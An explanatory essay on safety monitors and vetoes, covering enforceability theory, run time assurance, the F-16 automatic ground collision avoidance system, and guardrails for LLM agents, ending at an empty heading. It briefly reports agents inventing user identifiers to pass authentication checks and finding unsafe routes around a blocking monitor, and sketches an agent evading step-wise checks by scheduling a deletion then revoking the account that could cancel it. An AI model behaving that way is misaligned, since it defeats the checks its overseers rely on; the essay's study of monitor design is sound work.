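# When an AI Safety Veto Is Itself Dangerous, and How to Limit Needless Interventions

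## What a safety veto is, and what stopping a system can guarantee

A safety veto is the authority of a monitor, a component that watches another system, to block, override, stop or weaken that system's action when the monitor judges it unsafe. Lift doors have a simple veto in which a sensor detects an arm in the gap and the motor reverses. Some fighter aircraft have one that takes the controls from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Developers now put vetoes around AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call other software with little human supervision. The reasoning is much the same in each case. Nobody can fully verify the pilot or the neural network, so designers let a smaller and simpler component overrule it.

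The backup action is whatever happens once the monitor intervenes, such as the doors reopening, the aircraft pulling up or the program ending. Stopping does not always make a system safe. It nearly does for a lift, since the passenger can take the stairs. But an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a car on a level crossing is safer if it keeps going.

A monitor can raise a false alarm, intervening when no danger is near, or it can miss a real danger and fail to intervene. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on monitors that override controllers, that designers have to find the right balance between these errors for each system. A lift can tolerate false alarms because missing a person between the doors is far worse than reopening them unnecessarily. On a fighter aircraft, the acceptable rate of false alarms is very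 low because a needless recovery interrupts the mission.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the monitor intervenes, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases in which it doesn't. Dangerous cases are usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more needless interventions than useful ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, under a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%. The monitor stops 8 dangerous actions and about 100 harmless ones.

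"Nuisance intervention" is a broader term than "false alarm". It covers any intervention that was unnecessary or that came earlier than a competent operator would have acted. For example, if a driver heading for a wall intends to brake and the system brakes two seconds before the driver would have, the intervention is a nuisance even though the system detected a real hazard.

A veto can do harm in at least five ways. It can act on wrong data, as when a broken sensor turns a healthy flight into an emergency. It can act at the wrong moment, either so early that it takes over from someone who had the situation under control or so late that no recovery is possible. The backup action can be worse than carrying on. The task can go undone, which matters a good deal if the task was delivering blood or patching a server. Finally, the operators can switch the monitor off, after which it misses every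 danger. Hobbs and colleagues recount that one fighter pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make operators do this, so needless vetoes can also lead to missed ones.

### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that proving the correctness of a program made of several simultaneous processes requires establishing two essentially different kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "this program never stops with a wrong answer." A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "this program eventually stops."

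Lamport's example is a buffer that one process fills with messages and another empties. The safety property is that the number of messages never drops below zero or exceeds the buffer's capacity. Lamport could prove this while allowing runs in which one process takes every turn and the other never moves. Such runs are useless, but they keep the count within its limits, so only a proof of liveness has to exclude them.

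Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the two ideas into mathematics. They model a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that has ended just repeats its last state for ever) and a property P as a set of such runs. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run σ, α for any finite beginning, and β for any continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
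- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A run that breaks a safety property has an identifiable point after which nothing can repair it. A liveness property has no such point, because the good thing it requires might still happen, however badly the run has gone so far. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is the smallest one that contains P, and whatever else P requires is a liveness property.

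Suppose an agent must move 1,000 files from an old server to a new one without deleting any file that has no backup. The backup rule is a safety property, and the requirement that every file eventually arrive is a liveness property. A monitor that halts the agent at its first step ensures that the rule is never broken, but no file ever moves. If the monitor were scored on misses alone, it would look flawless, because its miss rate is zero even though its false-alarm rate is 100%.

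Real monitors can come close to this extreme. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the monitor either terminates the agent or prompts it to reconsider. In tests in physical environments, agents completed 10.42% of their tasks under a setting that put safety ahead of progress.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping

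A monitor that can do nothing but end a program can enforce only safety properties. Fred Schneider showed this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for every mechanism that watches a program step by step and terminates it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way.

A monitor observes only one run of a program, not what the program might have done instead, so the rules it enforces must judge each run by itself. This excludes some ordinary security rules, such as those against leaking secrets. Whether an output leaks a secret depends on whether a different secret would have changed the output, and the monitor can't determine that from a single run.

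The monitor also has no information about the program's future steps. Suppose a run is acceptable as a whole, but its first half alone is not. The program might stop halfway, and a monitor that had allowed the first half would then have allowed a violation. The monitor therefore has to reject the first half, which also blocks the acceptable run. So a terminating monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if every initial part of an acceptable run is itself acceptable. Finally, the monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, because it cannot wait forever to find out whether the program will finish. Rules that meet all of these conditions are safety properties by definition.

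Schneider illustrates the limit with a shop. A monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. If the seller does nothing, the monitor can never detect a violation, because the seller could still deliver later.

A monitor that rules out more runs than a safety property requires still enforces that property, so the theory places no limit on how strict a monitor can be. Schneider warned of "potentially significant adverse consequences" from this and pointed to the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs at all. Combining monitors can also add strictness, because the combination allows only the runs that every monitor allows. This makes it easier to build a complicated policy from simple ones, but five independent monitors that each stop 2% of harmless runs will together stop nearly 10% of them.

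The converse is false, because a monitor that can only terminate a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example, which matters for any system that moves, is a rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because breaking it is a definite bad event at a definite moment. Terminating the program cannot prevent that event, because the clock keeps running. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, since no more steps then occur. Basin, Jugé and colleagues later built this distinction into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, which separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passage of time, or the fall of an aircraft whose autopilot has just shut down.

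The theorem is still relevant to language models. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) and *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) both start from Schneider's limit when they set out what a monitor can do for an AI agent. His practical conditions also still apply. The monitor needs enough control to stop the target, its input must match what the target is doing, and the target must not be able to tamper with the monitor.

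### Monitors that edit

A monitor can do more than halt a program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) describe monitors that rewrite the stream of actions between a program and the world. They distinguish four types by what each can do. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, a suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all three.

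The file-moving agent shows why the extra powers are useful. If it tries to delete a report that has no backup, truncation ends the whole migration. Suppression blocks the deletion and lets the agent continue with the other files. Insertion makes the missing backup and then allows the deletion, so the migration finishes without breaking the rule.

Once a monitor can rewrite behaviour, somebody has to say what counts as doing it well. Ligatti and colleagues make two demands:

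- Soundness: everything that comes out of the monitor obeys the rule.
- Transparency: if the program's behaviour already obeyed the rule, the monitor preserves its meaning.

They call a monitor "conservative" if it is sound but need not be transparent. They observe that such a monitor can enforce any rule by always emitting the same fixed actions, or none, assuming that a program which has not started has broken no rule. The halted file-mover is an example, since it breaks no rule but is not transparent. Most discussion of AI guardrails is about soundness, which limits misses, rather than transparency, which limits false alarms.

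How much the editing powers add depends on how strictly one reads "preserves its meaning". Under the strict reading, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, the monitor must pass each action of a lawful run before it considers the next. For programs that may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the safety properties. Under the looser reading, a lawful run only has to come out equivalent in the end, and the edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs. It does this by holding actions back until the sequence so far is lawful, then releasing them together. In their example, a customer takes apples and pays for them, in either order. The monitor logs whichever action comes first and emits both when the other arrives. If the other never arrives, it emits neither.

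The trick works only if the program can continue without the result of the action being held back, which is a particular problem for AI agents. Ligatti and colleagues note that interactive programs often need an action to return a value before they can continue. For example, an agent that searches a database has to read the result before it can choose its next step, so holding back the search stalls the agent. Reads can usually go through at once, but a payment is harder because the agent may need a confirmation number that the service returns only after the payment has gone through.

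Dropping an action also leaves the agent running with the same goal, so a monitor that does this must be designed to handle repeated attempts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, discusses measurements on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. In those tests, models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after a monitor had blocked the direct one.

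But blocking a dangerous action can serve both safety and liveness when that action would also ruin the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) put small deterministic checks in front of an agent's tool calls, each a few lines of Python that compare the call's arguments with the state of a database. On a benchmark that scores only the final state, blocking bad calls raised the share of tasks the agents completed, because those calls would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to complete.

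### When the stop itself breaks the rule

Schneider's condition that every initial part of an acceptable run must be acceptable is a technical premise in a proof. The advice "when in doubt, stop" relies on the same assumption, which is often false.

A program that transfers £100 between bank accounts debits one account and then credits the other. The complete run is fine, but if a monitor detects something odd after the debit and terminates the program, the sender has lost £100 and the recipient has received nothing, which is the outcome everyone was trying to avoid. To enforce "no money goes missing" at every step, a monitor that can only terminate programs would have to forbid the debit, which would prevent all transfers.

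Stopping the system after the debit but before the credit violates both a liveness property and a safety property. The liveness property is that every debit eventually leads to a credit, which can no longer happen. The safety property, the first example Lamport ever gave of one, is that a program with correct input must not stop without the correct output. This property restricts where a program may stop, and the monitor violated it by stopping the program in the wrong place.

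This problem did not appear with the rule about backups because that rule happens to satisfy Schneider's condition. Halting the file-mover at any point leaves no file missing. A second reasonable rule might require all the files of one project to be on the same server when nobody is moving them. Halting after file 600 of 1,000 would break that rule, and whoever wrote the monitor may not know it exists.

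Database designers dealt with this decades ago for records within a database by making transfers atomic, so that either the whole transaction takes effect or none of it does. The edit automaton with its log of withheld actions models the same thing. Atomicity is harder to achieve for AI agents because they act across many systems that share no such mechanism. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday by reserving a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email, so the consequences of stopping the agent depend on which steps it has completed.

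*Atomix* lets tools run when the agent calls them but delays making their effects permanent until the runtime determines that the effects of a whole group of calls can become permanent together. The group is usually one phase of the agent's work, larger than a single call and smaller than the entire job. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) leaves open whether an abort should undo the whole task, one tool call, or something in between. Researchers have studied coordinated rollback for databases and cloud applications but, according to the same paper, not for the mix of files, databases and web services that one agent touches. When several agents are working, undoing one agent's writes must also not undo another's.

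A monitor also has to track how far the agent has got in its task, and current designs do this poorly. In the guardrail systems that *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reviews, the monitor checks actions against a fixed, handwritten list of forbidden ones. It doesn't model the task's progress or record what the agent has already done, so it cannot distinguish the moment before the debit, which is the best time to stop, from the moment after it, which is the worst.

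### Lawful, and already too late

The transfer passes through an unacceptable state before reaching an acceptable end. A system can also be in a state that breaks no rule but from which every path leads to a violation.

A car travels toward a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The rule is "do not hit the wall". At 20 metres from the wall, the car has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer avoid the collision. A monitor that waits until then to brake as hard as possible will reduce the impact speed to about 9 m/s (32 km/h), but it will fail to enforce the rule.

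Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the two ideas by defining two sets of states. Allowed states satisfy the rule now, and safe states are the allowed states from which a specific backup action will keep satisfying it forever. In the remaining allowed states, disaster has not yet occurred but is inevitable. A monitor therefore has to intervene before the system leaves the safe set. The time available is the number of seconds until the system reaches the edge of that set, which is one second for this car at 45 metres.

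The safe set depends on how well the car can brake. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the stopping distance doubles to 50 metres, and a monitor that still uses 25 is worse than no monitor, because people are relying on it. A monitor programmed always for a wet road would repeatedly brake 25 metres too early on dry days, even though the driver can see there is plenty of room. Setting a threshold that avoids both errors requires knowing the state of the road.

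Looking one step ahead is not enough either. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second whether the car will be in the wall at the next check. The car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor does not intervene until the wall is 2 metres away, which is too late to stop. AI agents can present the same problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that runtime monitors, the most practical protection now available for them, give only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. An agent can take a series of steps that each pass inspection and still reach a state with no acceptable way out, for example by scheduling a mass deletion for midnight and then revoking the only account that could cancel it.

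### Run time assurance

Engineers of physical systems have a general design for this, called run time assurance. A primary controller does the work, and it can be a human, a neural network or anything else too complicated to verify. A backup controller can perform one or a few simple manoeuvres, and a monitor selects which controller's commands reach the machinery. The safety argument depends only on the monitor and the backup, so the primary controller can change without anyone having to repeat the proof.

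Hobbs and colleagues set out one version as an algorithm. At every clock tick, the monitor computes where the primary controller's proposed command would put the system one tick later, then simulates the backup action from that point to the end. If the simulated path never leaves the allowed states and finishes somewhere the system can remain, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it starts the backup action immediately.

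When the car is 28 metres from the wall, still at 20 m/s, with ten ticks a second, one more tick would bring it to 26 metres. Braking works from there, so the monitor lets the car drive on. At 26 metres, one more tick would bring it to 24, where braking fails, so the monitor brakes and the car stops with a metre to spare. The car can always stop in time because, before allowing another tick of driving, the monitor confirms that the backup will work from where that tick leads. This guarantee holds for the model of the car, and for the real car only as far as the model is right.

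The design requires a state in which the system can safely remain. For a car, Hobbs and colleagues suggest standing still in a safe location. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a circle it can fly indefinitely, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. For the bank program, the equivalent would be the moments before a debit and after a credit. The tutorial also describes extra monitors for the veto. A failure monitor keeps the system from acting on stale or broken sensor data, and an interlock monitor blocks manoeuvres that the computer can calculate but that would do damage, such as a sudden move by a robot physically attached to another.

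The Simplex architecture, an older approach, gives the primary controller full authority until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, where the monitor switches all control to the backup. This design is simple to verify and easy for a human to understand, but the switch is abrupt. If control returns to the primary controller as soon as the danger passes, the system can also chatter, switching repeatedly between the two. To prevent this, designers often latch the switch so that the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds.

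Alternatively, the monitor can correct the intended command rather than replace it, by choosing the closest command that satisfies the safety constraints. It minimises ‖u − u*‖² subject to those constraints, where u* is the primary controller's intended command and u is the command sent. If the intended command is already safe, the monitor leaves it unchanged. This is close to what Ligatti and colleagues meant by transparency, in a form that a car can use.

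However, the monitor that makes the smallest correction does not necessarily intervene latest. Define the car's margin as h = 16d − v², where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed, so that h is positive exactly when the car can still stop. A common kind of constraint limits how fast the margin may shrink, say to a rate of h per second. The permitted acceleration is then at most h/(2v) − 8. A driver who holds a steady 20 m/s gets no correction until 45 metres from the wall. If the car were still at 20 m/s at 40 metres, the monitor would require braking of at least 2 m/s², at 30 metres at least 6, and at 25 metres the full 8. The switch would do nothing until about 25 metres and then brake fully. The gentler monitor therefore intervenes a full second earlier, and whether that is less of a nuisance depends on whether the driver minds early, light braking more than late, hard braking.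 Letting the margin shrink ten times as fast moves the first correction from 45 metres to 27, but the braking is then nearly as abrupt as the switch's. The F-16's automatic recovery is similarly late and forceful, with a single hard pull-up that begins at almost the last moment.

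## How the F-16's automatic recovery decides when to act

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over the Arizona desert while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The turn became a dive, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" ("two" was the student) at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. An automatic voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". Hobbs and colleagues recount that, at about the time of the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, the pilot regained consciousness during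 the recovery and pulled harder.

The warnings had worked, but nobody in the cockpit was awake to act on them. According to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025), pilots are usually incapacitated for 28 seconds after such a blackout, far longer than this dive allowed. Disoriented or distracted pilots also fly working aircraft into the ground, and Lockheed Martin attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

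### From the simulated recovery to the real one

Auto GCAS is a run time assurance system in which the primary controller is a human. Its monitor repeatedly simulates a recovery starting at that moment, and the system takes over when the simulated recovery would only just clear the ground.

*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by a former flight-test engineer who rode in the back seat of the aircraft used in the 1998 trials, gives the fullest description of the steps. The production system reached F-16 squadrons in 2014 and may differ in detail. In the test version, the computer started from the aircraft's current speed, attitude and position, and allowed for the fuel burned, the weight and drag of any weapons, and its own processing delay. It simulated the roll to wings level in full, then used a simpler model of the climb to calculate how much speed the aircraft could convert into height.

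The computer also carries a digital map of terrain heights and scans the part that the aircraft could reach, which depends on how the aircraft is manoeuvring. It compresses those heights into a two-dimensional profile, like a side view of the land ahead, and adds a safety buffer on top. The computer starts the recovery if the simulated recovery path meets the buffered profile. Otherwise, the pilot keeps control and the computer repeats the calculation with new data.

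In the 1998 version, two chevrons appeared on the pilot's display about five seconds before the autopilot took over and moved toward each other. The takeover came when their points touched, with a voice calling "Fly-up! Fly-up!" If the aircraft was upside down, the autopilot first pushed the nose away from the ground at negative 1 g while rolling upright at 180 degrees per second. Once the bank angle fell below 90 degrees, it began a 5 g pull-up, increasing the force by about 4 g per second. If the aircraft was flying too slowly to sustain 5 g, the autopilot pulled as many g as the wings could produce.

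The recovery is rough on purpose. Mark Skoog, who directed the tests, saw "no reason to be delicate" about the roll and expected pilots to bang their heads on the canopy. During one demonstration the initial push flung a data cartridge through the cover of its case and into the canopy.

The computer returns control to the pilot as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain. In the test version, a voice announced "You got it!" at that point. The aircraft is then climbing, but it is not strictly safe, because a pilot who is still unconscious could let it fall again. The monitor keeps running, however, and when the test aircraft cleared one peak with another just behind it, the computer commanded a second short pull-up.

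### Why preventing collisions comes third

Hobbs and colleagues give the top-level requirements in order of precedence, with examples:

- Do no harm. The recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. The pilot must be able to interrupt it, and it must not start if a subsystem it depends on has failed.
- Do not interfere. The recovery must not start during a landing. The pilot must be able to switch the system off and choose the level of protection, and the terrain data must be accurate enough to avoid nuisance recoveries.
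- Prevent collisions. The recovery must start when the projected path meets the terrain plus its buffer, and must consist of a roll to wings level and a pull-up.

Ranking collision avoidance last makes sense even for a collision avoidance system, because an aircraft spends almost all its time in no danger of hitting the ground. A fault that triggers dangerous recoveries therefore has far more opportunities to cause a death than the monitor has to prevent one. Suppose a fleet flies 200,000 hours a year and would lose four aircraft a year to ground collisions without the system. If a monitor prevents all four collisions but flies a healthy aircraft into the ground once every 50,000 hours, four aircraft still crash. A monitor that intervenes less readily, causing no crashes but missing one emergency in four, loses only one.

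*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on fitting such systems to light aircraft, expresses this as a risk ratio. The numerator is the number of collisions that the system by design cannot prevent, tries but fails to prevent, or causes. The denominator is the number of collisions expected without the system. The first monitor above has a ratio of 1, which means it does not reduce the number of collisions, and the second has a ratio of 0.25.

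The ratio counts every collision equally, so it doesn't treat causing a collision as worse than failing to prevent one. LeClair and colleagues argue separately that endangering a safe aircraft is worse than failing to rescue one already in danger. They propose a limit of one failed rescue per 1,000 flight hours. For faulty activations that create a risk of collision, their limit is one per 10,000 hours near airports and one per 100,000 hours in cruise.

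Even the strictest of these limits, the one for cruise, would let the system create a new danger about as often as American general aviation now has a fatal accident, which the same study puts at 0.98 per 100,000 hours. The proposal therefore depends on pilots noticing a faulty recovery and disconnecting the system. LeClair and colleagues think pilots very probably would in clear daylight, but are less confident about flight in cloud, where the pilot has to check other instruments before deciding that the recovery is wrong.

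"Do not interfere" outranks collision prevention because pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version for light aircraft, adds that repeated needless pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot. That version does nothing if it cannot confirm that the danger is real or that its recovery would help.

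Doing nothing is a reasonable default because an alert pilot is usually at the controls. But when the pilot is unconscious, a monitor that shuts itself down over a doubtful sensor reading removes the only protection left.

### Conditions that block the recovery

Auto GCAS does not act during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up beside a tanker could itself cause a crash. It also does not act at very low speed or when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air is very steep, because the aircraft may be unable to complete the manoeuvre safely. The system must warn the pilot when the speed is too low for a recovery.

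Landing is difficult for the system because every normal landing looks like a slow collision with the ground. The 1998 version treated moving the landing-gear handle down as a sign that the pilot intended to land, and went into standby. It also went into standby when the pilot opened the refuelling door or selected the alternate flap setting. Raising the gear restored protection, so a pilot who touched the runway and took off again did not have to remember to switch it back on.

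Each of these rules keeps the system from preventing some crashes. If a pilot lowers the landing gear and then descends into a hill short of the runway, the system will not intervene. LeClair and colleagues count this as a collision that the system by design cannot prevent, but it should still count toward the miss rate.

The system also checks its own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a broken inertial navigation system, which must not cause the computer to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A set of hardware and software tests called System Wide Integrity Management guards against single failures of this kind. In general, such checks can look for a missing "heartbeat", the regular signal a working component sends, or for readings outside a plausible range. If a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS enters a failed mode, in which it cannot start a recovery,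 and stays there until the failure clears.

The system can sometimes keep working when it loses a signal. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) notes that the system relies on GPS and the digital terrain map. The 1998 version also used a radar altimeter to compare the ground below with the map. The altimeter couldn't detect the ground whenever the aircraft was upside down, which is one of the attitudes in which a disoriented pilot most needs help. The computer then continued to protect the aircraft using the height from its inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion.

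### What the pilot can overrule

Pilots can start a recovery themselves, interrupt one in progress, or turn the system off. They can also choose between two settings. "Norm" uses buffers adequate for most flying, and "min" uses smaller buffers, which give less protection but let a pilot fly very low without nuisance recoveries.

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the 1998 team at first let them override the autopilot at any moment by moving the stick. In testing, a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The team therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery but still let the pilot pull up harder. To stop the recovery, the pilot had to press a paddle switch on the stick or push the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

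This left the pilot able to override the recovery but removed most of the ways to do so by accident. A startled pilot can easily nudge the stick, but is less likely to press the paddle accidentally.

### Time available

A monitor that waits until the last moment still needs a definition of "too early". The designers based this definition on the time available, which is zero when a recovery started at that moment would just touch the ground.

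Researchers ran a flight study in 1995 to find out how much available time pilots would accept. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors, and began an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the manoeuvre. From these results the designers set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available than that is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

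Suppose an F-16 is diving over flat ground at 200 m/s, with its nose 30 degrees below the horizon. In a 5 g pull-up, gravity cancels roughly 1 g, which leaves 4 g, or about 39 m/s², to bend the flight path upward. The path is then close to an arc of a circle whose radius is the speed squared divided by that acceleration:

200² / 39 ≈ 1,020 m

The height lost in turning from a 30-degree dive to level flight is the radius times (1 − cos 30°):

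1,020 × 0.134 ≈ 140 m

The aircraft is descending at 200 × sin 30° = 100 m/s, so it loses another 150 m if the recovery waits 1.5 seconds. The recovery should therefore begin between about 140 m and 290 m above the ground. Starting at 200 m leaves 0.6 seconds to spare, which is late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to work. Starting at 400 m leaves 2.6 seconds, which counts as a nuisance, and starting at 100 m is too late to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

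This calculation ignores the time needed to roll upright and the lag in the controls, both of which raise the whole window. At the 1998 aircraft's roll rate, rolling level from a 90-degree bank takes at least half a second, or about 50 m of height in this dive. The gradual build-up to 5 g takes roughly another 50 m.

The safety buffer also has to fit within the window. In this dive, a buffer of 500 feet (152 m) uses up the whole 1.5 seconds, so any added margin makes the recovery a nuisance. In a shallow dive of 5 degrees, the aircraft descends at only 17 m/s, and the same buffer triggers the recovery almost 9 seconds before the last possible moment, compared with 0.9 seconds for a 50-foot buffer. Low-level flight therefore needs the "min" setting. With the floor set at 50 feet, the 1998 test aircraft flew about 200 feet above desert hills and power lines at over 500 knots without one nuisance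 recovery.

The strength of the pull-up matters as much as the buffer, because a harder pull-up lets the monitor act later and therefore less often. If the aircraft in the example could pull only 2 g, it would lose more than 500 m in levelling out, and the monitor would have to act nearly four seconds earlier than with a 5 g recovery. A fighter pilot would find that much too early, since the pilot can pull 5 g by hand.

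The criterion's obvious weakness is that pilots in the study knew they were diving at the ground and were thinking about when to stop. A pilot chasing a target might pull up later and still be in control. Comfort also varied between pilots, enough that the analysis of the 1998 tests had to correct for it. A single figure of 1.5 seconds will therefore be slightly early for some pilots and slightly late for others.

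### The record

The Air Force's latest figure, in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports 12 F-16s, plus three F-22s.

In two of the rescues, both in Nevada in 2020, the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science. Both pilots had lost consciousness but woke up and helped with the recovery. Recovering from a steep, fast dive takes a lot of height. A simulated blackout in the 1998 aircraft ended 55 degrees nose-down at 530 knots, and by the formula above, the pull-up from there takes about 2,600 feet, not counting the height lost while rolling upright.

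The evidence on misses is encouraging but limited. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes it was built for, which implies a miss rate of about 2%. FAA VAIL Project reports no such crash on the F-16 in the more than eight years since the system arrived. In the tests that ended in 2010, according to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, but the test teams chose the dives. Real emergencies are a much smaller sample, and even 12 successes out of 12 would be statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 22%.

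None of these counts includes needless recoveries in service, so they give no false-alarm rate. In the system's early years, the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems found in the field, according to *Fruits of Labor*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on the 2016 rescue.

### Blending instead of switching

A newer design takes control from the pilot gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes testing it on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, during five flights in September 2024. A human pilot tried to break the limits.

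The computer simulates a backup action, here a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest margin h that the aircraft would have at any point if the backup began now. It then sends the controls a weighted average of what the pilot wants and what the backup would do:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how sharply the backup's share of control grows near the limit. If h is in feet and β is 0.01, that share is under 1% at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero.

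The flights covered 14 test points, with limits on g-force, altitude and position. In one test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700, and the pilot tried to fly through each in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot demanded far more than the permitted 4 g, and the aircraft exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the controls lagged slightly behind the commands. That test provides little evidence about blending, because the computer enforced the g-limit by capping the command.

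A floor at 18,700 feet also leaves room to recover from a mistake. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point in still air, and nobody has yet flown this design toward a mountain.

Whether blending causes fewer nuisances depends on how "nuisance" is defined. Altunkaya and Özkol describe a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive", meaning that at least one control goes to its permitted maximum and the aircraft just touches the buffer at its lowest point. By that standard, a gentle early correction is almost by definition a nuisance, because the pilot could have waited and then pulled harder. Blending makes more sense when the pilot wants to stay near a limit for a long time, such as when flying along the edge of permitted airspace, where repeated 5 g recoveries would be intolerable.

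Altunkaya and Özkol use similar mathematics to produce a late, hard pull-up instead. Their controller uses only the aircraft's current state, without simulating a path, and adjusts its timing to the pitch, bank and speed. It recovered the aircraft from 849 of 850 simulated dives. They report no nuisance activations, though so far only in simulation.

### Light aircraft

Small propeller aircraft can't climb like a fighter, and their autopilots generally command less than 2 g, so a system that could only climb straight ahead would have to act early. Because slow aircraft can turn tightly, designs for them simulate at least three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The monitor can wait as long as any one of them still works. Early flight tests led LeClair and colleagues to suggest that an effective system with several escapes may need much less g than engineers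 had assumed.

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated one such system for the FAA in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*. They measured its failures to prevent collisions separately from its needless interventions. To measure the failures, they simulated more than 60,000 emergencies in varied terrain, wind and flight conditions. The system prevented a collision in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures occurred near the aircraft's minimum flying speed in very mountainous terrain.

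To test for nuisance activations, the researchers replayed more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s, a common training aircraft, and checked when the system would have taken over. It would have done so needlessly at least once in 34.05% of them. They took the flight paths from the aircraft's position broadcasts and had to reconstruct the bank and pitch angles. Errors in the broadcast altitude caused some of the false activations, so the true share may be lower, but it would probably still be too high for pilots to tolerate.

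Most nuisance recoveries happened near airports, during practice landings and simulated emergencies. A Cessna 172 has fixed wheels, so there is no gear handle to show that the pilot means to land. Instead, the software suppressed recoveries in zones around runways. This reduced nuisance recoveries considerably but didn't prevent them when a pilot approached the ground in a way the zones didn't cover.

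A system with a miss rate under 2% could save many lives if pilots left it on. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent about 110 deaths a year in American general aviation. A different version of the software did better in actual flights, and LeClair and colleagues report few nuisances in 53 flights. Those flights totaled only 61.3 hours, too few to show that the software meets the proposed goal of at most one nuisance per 1,000 hours of cruising above mountains.

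## What F-16 pilots came to trust, and why

Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force put six systems on the F-16 to warn pilots that they were about to hit the ground. Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on collision avoidance, told Air Force Magazine that the warnings often came too early, and that pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off. The accident rate per flight hour stayed the same. Pilots can switch off Auto GCAS too, so it saves lives only if they leave it on.

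Switching a monitor off can cause more deaths than the monitor's own misses. The Air Force's figures imply that Auto GCAS misses 2% of dives that would otherwise end in a crash. At that rate, if pilots always leave the system on, 2 of every 100 such dives end in a crash. If they have it off for 10% of their flying, and dangerous dives are equally common then, about 12 do. Ten of those 12 crashes happen with the system off, so eliminating every miss would not prevent them.

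### The test pilots and engineers

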